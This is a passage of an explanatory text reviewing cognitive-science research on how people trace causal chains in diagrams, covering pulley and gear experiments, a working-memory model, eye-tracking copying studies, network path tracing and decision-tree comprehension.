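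In a second experiment, Hegarty and Sims tracked the eyes of 20 students. The later the part in question came in the chain, the longer the students looked at the parts before it. They spent less than 7 per cent of their time on the diagram looking at parts after it. Some of those glances may have been students getting to know the drawing, or errors by the eye tracker. Hegarty and Sims also allow that students sometimes worked backwards from the end, so they may not have used only the piecemeal method.

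Relational complexity is easy to count for this task, although Hegarty didn't measure it. Each inference relates about three variables: how one part moves, how it touches the next, and how the next part moves. As in any simple chain, a question about a later part takes more of these inferences but not more complex ones, so people took longer to answer it.

### Errors late in the chain

Some people also made errors. Hegarty and Sims gave everyone the Paper Folding Test, in which a person imagines folding a sheet of paper several times, and compared high scorers with low scorers. The table shows how often the low scorers were wrong about a motion. Guessing would produce errors about half the time.

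| Experiment | Low scorers | Pulley system | Beginning of chain | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | First | 2% | 8% | 42% |
| 1 | 17 | Second | 2% | 22% | 31% |
| 2 | 10 | First | 6% | 6% | 35% |
| 2 | 10 | Second | 1% | 9% | 28% |
| 3 | 22 | First | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| 3 | 22 | Second | 6% | 19% | 37% |

The high scorers were wrong less than 3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, 5 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third, with no reliable increase along the chain. With one exception in the third experiment, they weren't reliably faster than the low scorers. The two groups also divided their looking time in much the same way. So the low scorers seem to have used the same method but carried it out less accurately.

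Hegarty and Sims offer two explanations. A person may have some chance of error at each link, so longer chains give more opportunities to go wrong. Alternatively, the motions already worked out may accumulate in memory until some are lost. They write that they can't choose between these explanations from their data, and that separating them may be impossible.

The error rates hint that the risk of a mistake grows from link to link. If every link carried the same risk, errors should rise quickly at first and then level off towards 50 per cent, partly because a second reversed direction cancels the first. Assuming that the three positions are about evenly spaced, the error rate should then rise no more from middle to end than from beginning to middle. It rose more in four of the six rows, and in the first row it rose by 34 percentage points from middle to end, compared with 6 from beginning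 to middle. A growing memory load is the obvious possible explanation.

I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the groups were small and a late link can be hard for reasons other than its position in the chain. In the first system, for example, the last pulley runs on a different rope from the other two, so the reader has to switch ropes to reach it.

The third experiment, with 49 students, also tested whether the wording of the question was part of the difficulty. In one version people read a sentence, and in the other they saw an arrow drawn on a pulley and decided whether it pointed the right way. They were wrong 16 per cent of the time with sentences and 12 per cent with arrows. But the sentences did not add more errors or time for parts late in the chain than for parts early in it. If remembering a sentence used the same working memory capacity as remembering motions, sentences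 should have done the most harm late in the chain, where people have the most motions to remember.

### Remembering dots and remembering letters

Sims and Hegarty tested more directly which kind of memory the task uses. They gave 40 students something to remember while they solved each pulley problem. Half had to remember the positions of three dots in a four-by-four grid, and the other half six consonants. People made errors about 4 per cent of the time on both memory tasks when there was no pulley problem in between. Adding one raised errors by 11.7 percentage points for the dots and only 3.5 for the consonants.

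The second experiment, with another 40 students, tested whether dots are simply easier to forget, whatever comes in between. It added a verbal task in which people decided whether a sentence such as "A precedes B" correctly described a pair of letters. This took about as long as a pulley problem. Pulley problems harmed memory for dots more than the sentences did, while the sentences did more harm to memory for letters. This fits Baddeley's proposal of separate stores for images and for words, with mental animation relying on the store for images.

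The evidence that remembering dots interferes with solving pulley problems is weaker. In the first experiment, people who were remembering dots made more errors on the pulley problems than people who were remembering letters, but the test of whether the dots themselves were responsible did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The effect did not reappear in the second experiment. Sims and Hegarty suggest that the students in the two experiments may have prioritized the tasks differently. Those in the second did better on the pulleys and worse on the dots, as if they had put the pulleys first. Hegarty's 2004 review states without qualification that the visual load interfered more with mechanical reasoning, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

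One result from the second experiment may bear on relational complexity. People forgot the dots most often after questions about the middle pulley, even though the last pulley was further along the chain. Sims and Hegarty tentatively suggest that the middle pulley takes more memory to represent because it connects to more parts. But every participant saw the same pairings of dots with pulleys, so the dot patterns paired with the middle pulley may just have been harder to remember.

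These findings may not carry over in detail to diagrams of labelled boxes. A person can picture a rope sliding over a wheel, but there is little to picture in "P activates Q". Someone reading the pond diagram may be remembering the words "less oxygen", in which case letters would interfere more than dots. With these diagrams too, the results of earlier steps probably take up working memory that the reader needs for later steps.

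### A computer model of two pulleys

In *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning*, Hegarty describes a computer model of how this might happen. The machine has two pulleys and a weight. Hegarty divides its rope into five strands that move differently, which makes eight parts in all. Strand 1 is the end that someone pulls, strand 2 lies over pulley 1, and strand 4 lies under pulley 2.

The program is a set of if-then rules. Some rules read a part and its connections into memory. Others infer a part's motion from that of a part touching it. The program usually reads in a part on one cycle and infers its motion on the next. With no limit on memory, it animates all eight parts in causal order in 12 cycles. Hegarty doesn't claim that people literally use such rules. When people judge whether a knob on one gear will meet a groove on another, they take longer the further the gears have to turn,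 which suggests that they imagine the turning.

Hegarty then gave the memory a limited capacity, which caps the total activation of the parts in it. Each part has an activation between 0 and 1, and a rule can use a part only if its activation is at least 0.5. With a capacity of 4, the first four parts can each have an activation of 1. When strand 4 enters as the fifth part, each part's activation drops to 0.8.

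In Hegarty's activation table for a capacity of 4, each new part enters with an activation of 1. If that takes the total above 4, every activation shrinks in the same proportion. On cycle 9, for example, strand 5 and pulley 2 enter together. The activations of the five earlier parts add up to 4, so the new total would be 6, and every activation shrinks to four-sixths of its value. The earlier parts each drop from 0.8 to about 0.53, and the new ones from 1 to about 0.67.

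In the table below, the fourth column comes from Hegarty's figures. The last column applies the same pattern to a capacity of 3, for which she reports the outcome but not the activations.

| Cycles | Parts read in and then animated | Part whose motion the program needs | Its activation, capacity 4 | Its activation, capacity 3 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Strand 1 | None (someone pulls it) | – | – |
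| 3–4 | Strand 2 | Strand 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–6 | Strand 3, pulley 1 | Strand 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7–8 | Strand 4 | Strand 3 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 9–10 | Strand 5, pulley 2 | Strand 4 | 0.53 | 0.45 (too low) |
| 11–12 | Weight | Pulley 2 | 0.53 | Not reached |

With a capacity of 4, the program barely finishes. By cycle 11, the first five parts have fallen to 0.43, too low for any rule to use, but the weight's motion depends on pulley 2, which is still at 0.53.

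Hegarty reports that the program halts at cycle 8 when its capacity is 3. On that cycle it infers the motion of strand 4, which is the last motion it can work out. In the calculated figures, strand 4 drops to 0.45 when strand 5 and pulley 2 come in, so the program can no longer use it to work out how they move.

Hegarty compares the two settings to the two groups of people. Like the low scorers, the program with less capacity gets the early parts right and fails on the late ones, without being any slower on the parts it can do. Unlike the program, which stops, people in the experiment still had to answer true or false. If people who lost track guessed, they would be wrong about half the time, which is not far from the 42 per cent in the first row of the error table.

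The program halts on this machine because two parts come in together when memory is already full, not simply because the chain is long, although Hegarty doesn't make this point. If parts always came in one at a time, then once memory was full, the part just before the newest one would always have an activation of 0.56 with a capacity of 3, or 0.64 with a capacity of 4. Both are above the threshold, so the program could follow a single-file chain of any length.

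### Clearing out old results

A reader with limited working memory can compensate by using it better. Hegarty added three rules that delete a part from memory once the program has animated it and no part touching it is still waiting to be animated. With these rules, the program can finish with a capacity of 3.

The table suggests why this is enough. To animate strand 5 and pulley 2, the program needs only those two parts and strand 4. It no longer needs strands 1, 2 and 3 and pulley 1, which in the original version only took activation away from the rest. If the program deletes them in time, it never has to keep more than three parts, and all three can have full activation.

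So the high scorers in the experiments may have had more room in memory, or they may have been better at letting go of what they no longer needed. Hegarty thinks that both kinds of difference exist. (Writing each result on the diagram also helps, since the reader then has less to remember.)

A reader who deletes results, like one who keeps a single running result, gets the answer but can't explain it without going through the chain again.

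### Why the model's "4" is not the limit of four variables

Hegarty chose the values 3 and 4 to see what the program would do, and did not estimate either from people's performance. The model's failure at 3 and success at 4 are therefore not more evidence for the limit of four variables.

The model's 4 also measures something different from the limit of four variables. It is an amount of activation shared among everything in memory, and by cycle 11 the program is sharing it among eight parts. The four-variable limit concerns how many variables interact in one step, and each step here infers one part's motion from a neighbour's.

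The result also depends on the threshold of 0.5, for which Hegarty gives no separate evidence. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 0.4 would let the program finish with a capacity of 3, and a threshold of 0.6 would prevent it from finishing with a capacity of 4. A different machine would also change the result. The model does explain how stored results can interfere with a later step that is no harder than the earlier ones.

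### Machines that don't come apart

The piecemeal method works only if the reader can figure out one part before moving on to the next. Hegarty notes that some mechanical systems can't be divided this way. People's success with these systems is especially closely related to their spatial ability, which she attributes to the extra demand on spatial working memory.

Working through a diagram part by part can mislead a reader when three gears form a ring, each touching the other two. If the first gear turns clockwise, the second must turn anticlockwise, and so the third must turn clockwise. Each step is correct, but the third gear also touches the first, and two gears that touch can't both turn clockwise, so none of the gears can move. A reader who stopped at the third gear would confidently conclude that it turns clockwise. To avoid this mistake, they have to check the last gear against the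 first, which a simple chain never requires.

### Finding a rule for gears

When gears are in a row, people often stop mentally animating them altogether. Daniel Schwartz and John Black found in 1996 that people new to gear problems worked out the motion of each gear, often acting it out with their hands. With experience they answered faster and stopped gesturing, according to Davies's (2002) summary of the article. They had noticed that touching gears turn in opposite directions, so every other gear turns the same way. The first and last gears therefore turn the same way only if the number of gears is odd.

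Someone who knows that alternate gears turn the same way can count along a row of a hundred gears to work out which way the last one turns. A longer row takes more counting, but it doesn't add motions to remember. Hegarty reports that performance on gear problems is less related to spatial ability than performance on pulley problems is, and that it is somewhat related to verbal ability.

In *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, Munoz-Rubke, Hawes and colleagues (2025) found that people's spatial skills predicted their scores on a varied set of mechanical problems better than they predicted scores on a task with only gears and belts. One likely reason is that a few rules cover most gear and belt problems, though a narrow test could also give a weaker link for other reasons.

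People seem to discover the rule that gears alternate in direction by getting the individual steps right. Dixon and Kelley's *Theory Revision and Redescription* describes an experiment in which participants aged 8, 12 and 19 predicted which way the last gear in a system would turn. Many learned to trace the push from each gear to the next, and those who did were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Some then suddenly began calling the gears "clockwise" and "counterclockwise" in turn, without mentioning the pushing. Only the last gear moved on the screen, so they can't have seen the alternation there. They were more likely to discover it if they had traced accurately and repeatedly on recent problems.

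Dixon and Kelley argue that people noticed a pattern in their own correct steps. Those who found it were likely to try it on a new problem with a row of balance beams joined end to end. Finding the pattern this way resembles how people form chunks through repeated experience. It suggests that telling someone the rule isn't the same as letting them find it, though the experiment didn't compare the two.

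A similar rule works for the pond diagram. Each minus sign reverses the direction of change, so a reader can count the minus signs between fertiliser and larvae. If the number is even, more fertiliser leads to more larvae, and if it is odd, to fewer. There are two, so the reader can correctly conclude that more fertiliser leads to more larvae without thinking about algae.

A rule like this is reliable only if the reader checks that it applies. An uncrossed belt turns both of its pulleys the same way, so someone who counted the wheels in a machine with gears and belts could easily get the direction wrong. The rule also fails for the ring of three gears. The pump that keeps the pond's oxygen steady interrupts the causal chain, but both minus signs stay on the diagram, so a reader who only counts signs would miss the interruption.

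## Looking back at the diagram instead of remembering it

A reader who forgets which way an arrow points can look at it again. In the pulley experiments, students looked longer at the earlier parts of the chain when the question was about a later part. But the eye tracker couldn't show whether they were working out how those parts moved for the first time or checking something they had forgotten. The difference matters because a diagram that stays in view can store many details that would otherwise take up working memory.

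### Finding two nodes, then relating them

To tell from a family tree whether Anna is Peter's aunt, a reader has to find both names and work out from the lines how the two people are related. Körner (2011), in *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes in comprehension*, tested whether people do these two things separately. The diagrams were hierarchical, like family trees or computer folders. Some tasks required only finding two nodes, others only reasoning about how they were related, and the last experiment combined the two. Körner counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, in each phase of the task.

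Finding the nodes was much like any other visual search, and the diagram's structure mostly did not affect it. Reasoning usually came in a separate final stage, which crossing lines did affect. Körner calls this an economical way to read. There is little point in studying the lines around a node before knowing whether it is one of the two that matter.

If people work this way, someone who has just found both nodes shouldn't yet know how they are related. Körner, Höfler and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in Graph Comprehension* by changing the diagram while people were reading it. In one experiment, they masked the diagram as soon as the search had finished, and comprehension fell sharply. In another, they secretly changed the relation between the two nodes at that point, and participants mostly answered according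 to the changed diagram.

Each result has another possible explanation, but together they are fairly convincing. People in the second experiment might have noted the original relation and then replaced it when they looked at the lines again. But then people in the masking experiment should have been able to answer from memory. The mask might have disrupted what people had just seen, but in the second experiment, where nothing disappeared, people still relied on what they saw after the search.

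These experiments provide less evidence about memory for intermediate results, because the participants hadn't yet worked out the relation and so had no result to remember. A similar test with the pond diagram would hide it after a reader had found "fertiliser" and "larvae" but before they had followed any arrows. Hiding it once they had reached "less oxygen", and then showing only the remaining arrows, would test whether they remembered that result.

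### Copying one detail at a time

Copying tasks show more directly what people keep in mind, because they have to take details from one place and use them in another. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz showed in 1995 that people use less working memory in these tasks than standard memory tests would predict, according to *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* (Kumle, Li and colleagues, 2026).

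Pelz, in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, describes a version with real blocks. Ten people sat at a board with three areas: a model made of eight blocks in four colours, a supply of twelve loose blocks, and an empty workspace. They had to copy the model with one hand, as quickly as they could without errors, while Pelz recorded where they looked. Four sequences accounted for about 90 per cent of the moves. The right-hand column below lists what a person has to remember for each.

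| What the person does for one block | What they have to remember |
|---|---|
| Looks at the model, picks up a block, looks at the model again, puts the block down | The colour, then the position |
| Looks at the model, picks up a block, puts it down | The colour and the position together |
| Picks up a block, looks at the model, puts the block down | The colour from an earlier look, then the position |
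| Picks up a block, puts it down | The colour and the position from an earlier look |

Pelz describes the sequence in the top row as typical. A person looks at a red block in the model, picks up a red block from the supply, then looks at the model again to see where it goes. They look up each detail just before they need it, even though they could have learned the position on the first look, since one colour and one position are well within anyone's capacity.

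People reading graphs also look back and forth. In 1998 Carpenter and Shah recorded the eye movements of college students reading line graphs. According to Kim and Lombardino (2015), in *Comparing Graphs and Text*, the researchers divided each graph into its two axes, lines, labels and title. The students identified values from the axes and labels, took the pattern from the lines, and combined the two. As they did so, they looked repeatedly among the labels and values, according to *Graph schema and best graph type to compare discrete groups*. They don't seem to have learned what each line stood for and then worked from memory.

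The same article reports that people compared two groups in a graph faster when the groups were next to each other. This is a reason to put the labels and signs in a causal diagram right beside their arrows.

Kim and Lombardino had 78 students answer questions about small bar graphs and short sentences, such as whether a girl had more turtles than birds. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers were wrong. Even so, as the graphs and questions became more complex, the students spent most of their time looking at the axes and labels instead of the bars. Time spent on labels therefore doesn't show that a reader is struggling.

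### When looking back takes more effort

If people look again because looking is easy, they should remember more when looking becomes harder. Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021) tested this in virtual reality in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*. Their 24 participants copied arrangements of eight unfamiliar objects, which they could carry only one at a time. The model they copied from was either in the same direction as the workspace or 45, 90 or 135 degrees away, so they sometimes had to turn a long way to see it.

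Copying an object required two details: which object it was and where it went. The researchers counted how many details people used between one look at the model and the next. People who picked up the right object but checked the model before placing it had used one detail, while those who placed it before looking again had used two.

When the model was in the same direction as the workspace, people used only one detail per look 60 per cent of the time. When it was 135 degrees away, they did so less than 30 per cent of the time and most often used two details. They used four details, enough for two whole objects, about 1 per cent of the time in the easiest condition and 10 per cent in the hardest. The average rose from about one detail per look to about two.

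People completed a display sooner when they looked back less often and used more details from each look, although the gain levelled off after about two details. To remember more, they had to study the model for longer first. They seem to have accepted slower work in return for having less to remember. The task may also have encouraged caution, since people had to correct any mistake before they could go on.

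The balance also depends on how hard the material is to remember. *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity* reports another copying experiment, in which people walked between the model, the supply and the workspace. Both the walking distance and the difficulty of the pattern affected the trade-off between looking again and memorizing. In *The cost-based balancing of sampling versus remembering in a naturalistic task*, Koolhaas, Zack and colleagues (2025) propose that people adjust how often they check a shopping list, for example, to maintain the balance they prefer between checking and remembering.

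Even a quick look back requires some memory. *Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* points out that people who frequently look back have less to store, but have to keep track of where things are as their eyes move. Someone who leaves a chain to check a label has to find their place in the chain again.

A diagram that fits on one page is like the easiest virtual reality condition, or easier, because looking back takes only an eye movement. A diagram that readers have to scroll through, or that is on a different page from its explanation, is more like the harder conditions. Readers would probably try to remember more of it, and would need longer to take it in.

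### Why looking back doesn't measure capacity

A reader may look at an arrow again because they have forgotten it, because they remember it but want to check, or because they never tried to remember it, since the page was there. The eye movement can be the same in all three cases.

People look again even when they still remember something useful, as the subtitle of *Mountains of memory in a sea of uncertainty* (Sahakian, Gayet and colleagues, 2023) indicates. Kumle and colleagues make the related point that the number of details per look measures how much information people used before looking again, which may be less than they remembered.

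Kumle and colleagues combined three datasets from the virtual-reality task, with 220 people in all. Moving the model from directly above the workspace to 90 degrees away had a very large effect on how much people remembered per look. Those who used more memory than others in the easy condition still tended to do so in the hard one, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When 30 of the participants repeated the task about a week later, their ranking was much the same.

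A hundred of the participants also took standard tests of working memory capacity and of attentional control, the ability to stay on a goal and ignore distractions. People with better scores used somewhat more memory per look, but the tests together explained only about 8 per cent of the differences between people. Kumle and colleagues suggest that some people may look back more because they care more about avoiding errors, while others care more about speed.

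In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link in one experiment and a reversed one in another. Participants copied a model pattern of six tilted bars on a screen, but could not see it while placing bars in the workspace. A separate test measured their memory capacity. Each experiment had 60 participants, and the table gives the results when the model was close to the workspace and when it was further away.

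| Experiment | Bars placed per look, model close | Bars placed per look, model further away | Correlation with capacity, close | Correlation with capacity, further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 1.41 | 1.58 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 30 seconds per pattern | 1.30 | 1.60 | −0.31 | −0.50 |

Under time pressure, people with more capacity placed fewer bars per look and were more likely to copy exactly one bar at a time. Zheng and colleagues speculate that these people were better at sticking to one method. Ranking participants' capacity by how much they copied per look would have tended to put them in the wrong order.

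The figures in the table are not directly comparable with those from virtual reality. Copying a bar requires two details, its tilt and its position, so 1.41 bars is nearly three details. Zheng and colleagues also excluded looks after which a person placed no bars, so their average could not fall below one bar.

The pulley experiments give another reason for caution. People with low and high spatial scores divided their looking time in much the same way, even though their error rates differed. If the low scorers were losing intermediate results, it didn't show in where they looked.

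A more direct test would be to hide the diagram just as a reader starts to look back, and ask what they expected to see. If they usually answered correctly, they had kept the information and were either checking it or avoiding the effort of relying on memory. If they usually couldn't answer, they had either forgotten it or never stored it. The test would need many questions, because a reader who has forgotten whether an arrow has a plus or a minus sign will guess correctly half the time.

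### Results that aren't on the page

In a copying task, the model contains every detail a person needs, but a causal diagram contains only the nodes, arrows and signs, not the intermediate results. A reader of the pond diagram who forgets the sign between oxygen and fish can recover it with one glance. A reader who forgets "less oxygen" has to work through two arrows again from fertiliser, and one who forgets "fewer fish" has to work through three.

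Recovering a forgotten result therefore takes more effort the further along the chain the reader is, while recovering a forgotten arrow takes about the same effort anywhere. If readers weigh this effort as people do in copying tasks, they should try to remember the latest result and look up each arrow as they reach it. The copying experiments can't confirm this, because their participants had no results to work out.

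Writing the results on the diagram makes them as easy to recover as the arrows:

```
fertiliser --(+)--> algae --(-)--> oxygen --(+)--> fish --(-)--> larvae
   more             more            less           fewer          more
```

The reader now needs only the last note and the next sign at each step, and can explain the whole chain afterwards. But the notes apply to just one question. Once the pump is keeping the oxygen steady, every note from "less" onwards is wrong, and a reader who trusts the notes will give the old answer.

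In 1997, Hegarty and Steinhoff let some people write notes on diagrams of mechanical systems while working out how the parts moved. A person could, for example, draw an arrow on each pulley after working out which way it turned. As Hegarty describes the results, only about half of the people allowed to take notes did so. Among people with low spatial ability, those who took notes made fewer errors than those who didn't.

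This probably overstates how much notes help, because people chose whether to make them. The note-makers may have been more careful, or more aware that they were losing track. It would be fairer to compare everyone who was allowed to make notes with everyone who wasn't. Hegarty also writes that the other students "were not able to use this strategy", but some of them may not have bothered.

People with high spatial ability made few errors on pulley problems anyway, so notes could not have improved their accuracy much. Half of the people made no notes, which suggests that leaving room for notes on a diagram isn't enough. A designer who knows which question readers will ask could print the results next to the nodes.

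Notes reduce how much a reader has to remember, but the variables still interact. In the invented diagram, S can block Q's effect on R, and T can stop S from blocking it. A reader could write "active" beside Q, S and T and still have to work out what this means for R.

### Numbered arrows, highlighting and interactive displays

A designer can also show readers which steps to take without giving the results. Jian and Wu (2014) studied how people build a mental picture of movement from a pair of diagrams. Readers who had numbered arrows followed them in order, while readers without arrows compared the two diagrams. Jian and Wu conclude that the numbers helped readers' thinking as well as directing their eyes. The numbers settled part of the planning, the order of the steps. But a reader can follow numbered arrows and still not understand how one step leads to the next, so eye movements alone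 don't show that the reader has integrated the chain.

Highlighting can help too, but the effect may be small. In *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2016) ran four experiments on ways to show a plan (a sequence of actions that leads to a goal). They tested layout, grouping, highlighting and interactivity while participants switched between the plan and another task. Highlighting the borders of steps improved performance on the main task, but only when the analysis controlled for differences in working memory.

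The effect of highlighting became visible once the researchers had allowed for differences between people, which suggests that it was modest compared with those differences. This doesn't mean that highlighting helped only people with poor memories. Tintarev and Masthoff also describe an earlier study by Conati and others in which layout did matter for people with low visual working memory. With complex displays, they answered more questions correctly when the layout was horizontal than when it was vertical.

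Whether an interactive display helps can depend on the length of the path. In *Time-Dependent Route Planning on Maps*, Bonerath, Carbon and colleagues (2025) drew a city as a node-link diagram in which different roads were congested at different times of day. Participants saw three routes that each visited several places in order, and chose the one with the least congestion at the times they would be travelling. A static version showed maps for all the periods side by side, while an interactive version showed one map for whichever period the participant selected.

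The interactive version was better for routes with more stops, and the static version was better for routes with fewer. The number of nodes and roads on the map had no effect on performance.

Bonerath and colleagues had predicted this result, though it would be surprising if memory were the only difficulty. The static version kept every period in view, while people using the interactive version had to remember the congestion from periods no longer on the screen. But with several maps side by side, people have to find the same places again on each map and then combine the answers. The effort this takes may grow with each extra stop, and for a short route it may be less than the effort of operating an interactive display.

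Körner and colleagues suggest that interactive diagrams could follow the order in which people read them. For example, a display could show only the nodes at first and add the lines once the reader had found the nodes they needed. Their experiments imply that readers would lose little, because people hardly seem to use the lines while searching for nodes.

If a step-by-step display of a causal chain removes each step when the next one appears, the reader can't look back and has to remember every result. It is safer to leave the earlier steps on the screen and add to them, preferably with each step's result beside its node. Being able to look back may partly explain why the children in Halford and colleagues' example did better with real blocks, since the growing stack kept the order visible.

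## What each extra hop costs a reader

A chain can be slow to read even when all of it stays in view. In studies of networks, decision trees and written rules, extra steps usually slowed readers but had little measurable effect on accuracy. When readers did fail badly, the main cause was the clutter around the path.

### Seconds per link

Ware, Purchase and colleagues (2002), in *Cognitive Measurements of Graph Aesthetics*, measured how each extra link in a path affects the reader. They showed 43 students diagrams with 42 nodes and asked whether the shortest path between two nodes had three, four or five links. The students were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

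The researchers fitted this equation to the response times, in seconds:

time = −4.970 + 1.390L + 0.01699B + 0.654C + 0.295R

L is the number of links in the shortest path, and B is the total bend at the path's nodes, in degrees. C is the number of lines that cross the path. R is the number of branches, meaning other links that lead off from its nodes. The constant, which appears to be −4.970, adds the same amount to every prediction, so it doesn't affect the difference between two paths.

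Suppose a path bends by 100 degrees in total, with two crossings and eight branches. The equation predicts 4.6 seconds if the path has three links and 7.3 seconds if it has five. The two extra links add 2 × 1.390 = 2.78 seconds.

In a real diagram, the other terms would rarely stay equal. A five-link path passes through two more nodes than a three-link path, and the path can bend or branch at each one. If each extra node adds a 30-degree bend and two branches, the longer path takes about 5 seconds more instead of 2.78. Layout can matter as much as length. A single right-angled bend adds 1.53 seconds, slightly more than a link, and two crossings add nearly as much as a link.

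Extending this equation to long causal chains would be a mistake because it covers only tracing. The students could get the right answer without knowing what any link meant.

The equation also can't be used to tell where readers start to fail. A straight-line fit assumes that each added link has the same effect. The paths also stopped at five links, so the data can't show whether many students would fail at a sixth.

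### Wrong turnings

Longer paths may be harder to trace partly because of links that aren't on them. Dawson, Munzner and McGrenere (2015), in *A search-set model of path tracing in graphs*, asked 12 people to show their progress on a tablet while they looked for the shortest path between two nodes. People often followed several paths before they found the right one, and went back over paths they had already tried. They also sometimes followed lines that seemed to connect but didn't.

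An earlier eye-tracking study by Huang and others found that people tend to take whichever branch points most directly at the goal. Dawson and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which the path from A to G runs through E and F. Another branch, through B and C to D, starts out closer to the straight line between A and G. A reader is likely to follow that branch first, reach a dead end at D, and start again, following six hops in total to find a three-hop path.

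This makes the figure of 1.39 seconds per link hard to apply to a simple chain. The pond diagram has no wrong turnings, so readers should find the path faster than in a network of 42 nodes, but working out what the path means should take them longer than counting.

### Networks that defeat their readers

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) used networks large enough for people to fail. Their 22 participants, all with a background in computer science, looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 diagrams. The diagrams had between 25 and 175 nodes, and two, four or six times as many links as nodes. Participants reported how many nodes lay between the two ends, from one to six, or said they were unsure.

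More than half of the answers were wrong or unsure once the diagram had 100 nodes with two links per node, 75 nodes with four, or 50 nodes with six. In the densest diagrams with 75 nodes or more, people were right about one time in six, which is what guessing would give.

The researchers also recorded pupil size, heart rate and the brain's electrical activity. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose as the problems got harder, then fell on the hardest ones. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think people had stopped trying. This analysis left out the "unsure" answers, so some people seem to have given up and answered anyway. The evidence is indirect, because the brain recordings were noisy and covered only the last five seconds before each answer. Heart-rate variability tended to rise with difficulty, perhaps because of stress.

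Response times fit the same explanation. In the densest diagrams, people took no longer on large networks than on small ones, partly because they quickly chose "unsure". A quick answer to a hard diagram can therefore mean the reader has given up.

The number of hops, or path length, explained little of the difficulty by itself, although the best pair of predictors combined it with crossings in the whole diagram. The number of nodes and the number of links each accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how hard the 42 problems were.

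This seems to contradict Ware's group, who found that path length mattered most and that crossings elsewhere in the diagram mattered little. But their networks were small and had few crossings. The students usually found the right path, so their times depended mostly on that path's own features. In a dense network with many crossings, people have to examine many other paths too.

Path length may also have predicted so little because adding links to a network creates shortcuts, so the densest diagrams, which were the hardest to read, would tend to have the shortest paths. Yoghourdjian and colleagues note that they hadn't designed the diagrams to separate these effects, and that most had more than one shortest path. Their results show that clutter can overwhelm a reader, but don't rule out that extra hops also make a diagram harder to read.

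Hale, McNeill and Bright (2017), in *Where'd it go?*, provide a cleaner comparison because they drew the same network in three layouts. It showed popular rail commutes between 347 areas of the United Kingdom, and the number of hops between any two areas was the same in each layout. The study gave 201 people up to 30 seconds to answer each question. People gave the right path length 74 per cent of the time when an algorithm placed connected areas close together, but only 46 per cent of the time when the areas were in their geographical positions. A third layout, which spread out the crowded parts of the map, did little better at 48 per cent.

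*Investigating Crossing Perception in 3D Graph Visualisation* (2025) also found that people were faster and more accurate when three-dimensional networks had fewer crossings. Accuracy rose from 44 to 67 per cent on one task and from 59 to 96 per cent on another. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of extra hops.

### Decision trees

Each node in a decision tree tests one property, such as whether an animal has feathers, and the result determines which branch to follow. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the conclusion, such as "bird". The number of steps down to that leaf is the closest equivalent to a hop count.

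Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, varied this number, which they call the question depth, from one to seven. It is the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. Their trees sorted animals into groups such as mammals and insects, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. The participants were computing and data-mining researchers, staff and students. Of these, 69 answered the simplest kind of question, classifying an animal from a list of its properties, and 52 completed all the tasks.

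For classification, the researchers ran 18 tests in which depth increased by one step while the number of leaves and branches per node stayed the same. People took significantly longer in 13 tests and rated the questions significantly harder in 16. Depth affected time and difficulty more than the number of leaves did, which makes sense because a reader classifying one animal can ignore most of the tree.

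People classified animals correctly 98 per cent of the time, regardless of depth. In the three harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the fall was not statistically significant.

The experiment could easily have missed a small risk of error at each step. If every step carried a 1 per cent risk, accuracy would fall from 99 per cent at a depth of one to about 93 per cent at a depth of seven. But between neighbouring depths it would fall by only about one percentage point, which is less than one extra wrong answer among 69 people.

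Accuracy depended more clearly on what people had to do with the path. In one of the harder tasks, they had to say which of an animal's properties would have to change for the tree to put it in a different group, which would have to stay the same, and which didn't matter. They were right 88 per cent of the time overall, with data-mining experts at 96 per cent and students at 83 per cent. Classifying an animal only requires following one path, while this task requires working out how the path would have to differ.

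This task was also slower, averaging 27 seconds per question compared with 18 for classification. But each extra level required another mouse click, so the times can't show how much of the delay came from thinking.

In another task, people checked whether a statement about animals agreed with the tree. Negating the statement made this harder, and Piltaver and colleagues report that it did so more than extra depth, leaves or branches. A designer might therefore help readers more by rewording a negated statement than by removing a hop.

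*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes training people to use decision trees to identify suspected cancer cases. How well they understood a tree depended on its characteristics, and the researchers built a model that could predict their understanding and choose a suitable tree. People also did better with trees chosen this way on a second set of cases, about Crohn's disease. A tree's depth may be one of several things to adjust for a particular reader.

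### New concepts in an explanation

Two related sets of experiments tested people on written rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* and told them that a computer had learned the food preferences or medical needs of various aliens. The study used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each participant saw some observations about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

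Some rules introduced a new concept that a later rule used. Under one rule, for example, the alien was "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news. Another rule gave the foods that suited a windy alien on the weekend. Someone who saw the alien coughing had to conclude that it was windy before applying the second rule. Each new concept is much like an extra hop, although some of them may have been parallel rather than part of one long chain.

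Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited another 900 people for *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* and added two tasks. In one, people used the rules to make a recommendation. In the other, they judged whether changing one observation would change whether a given recommendation was correct.

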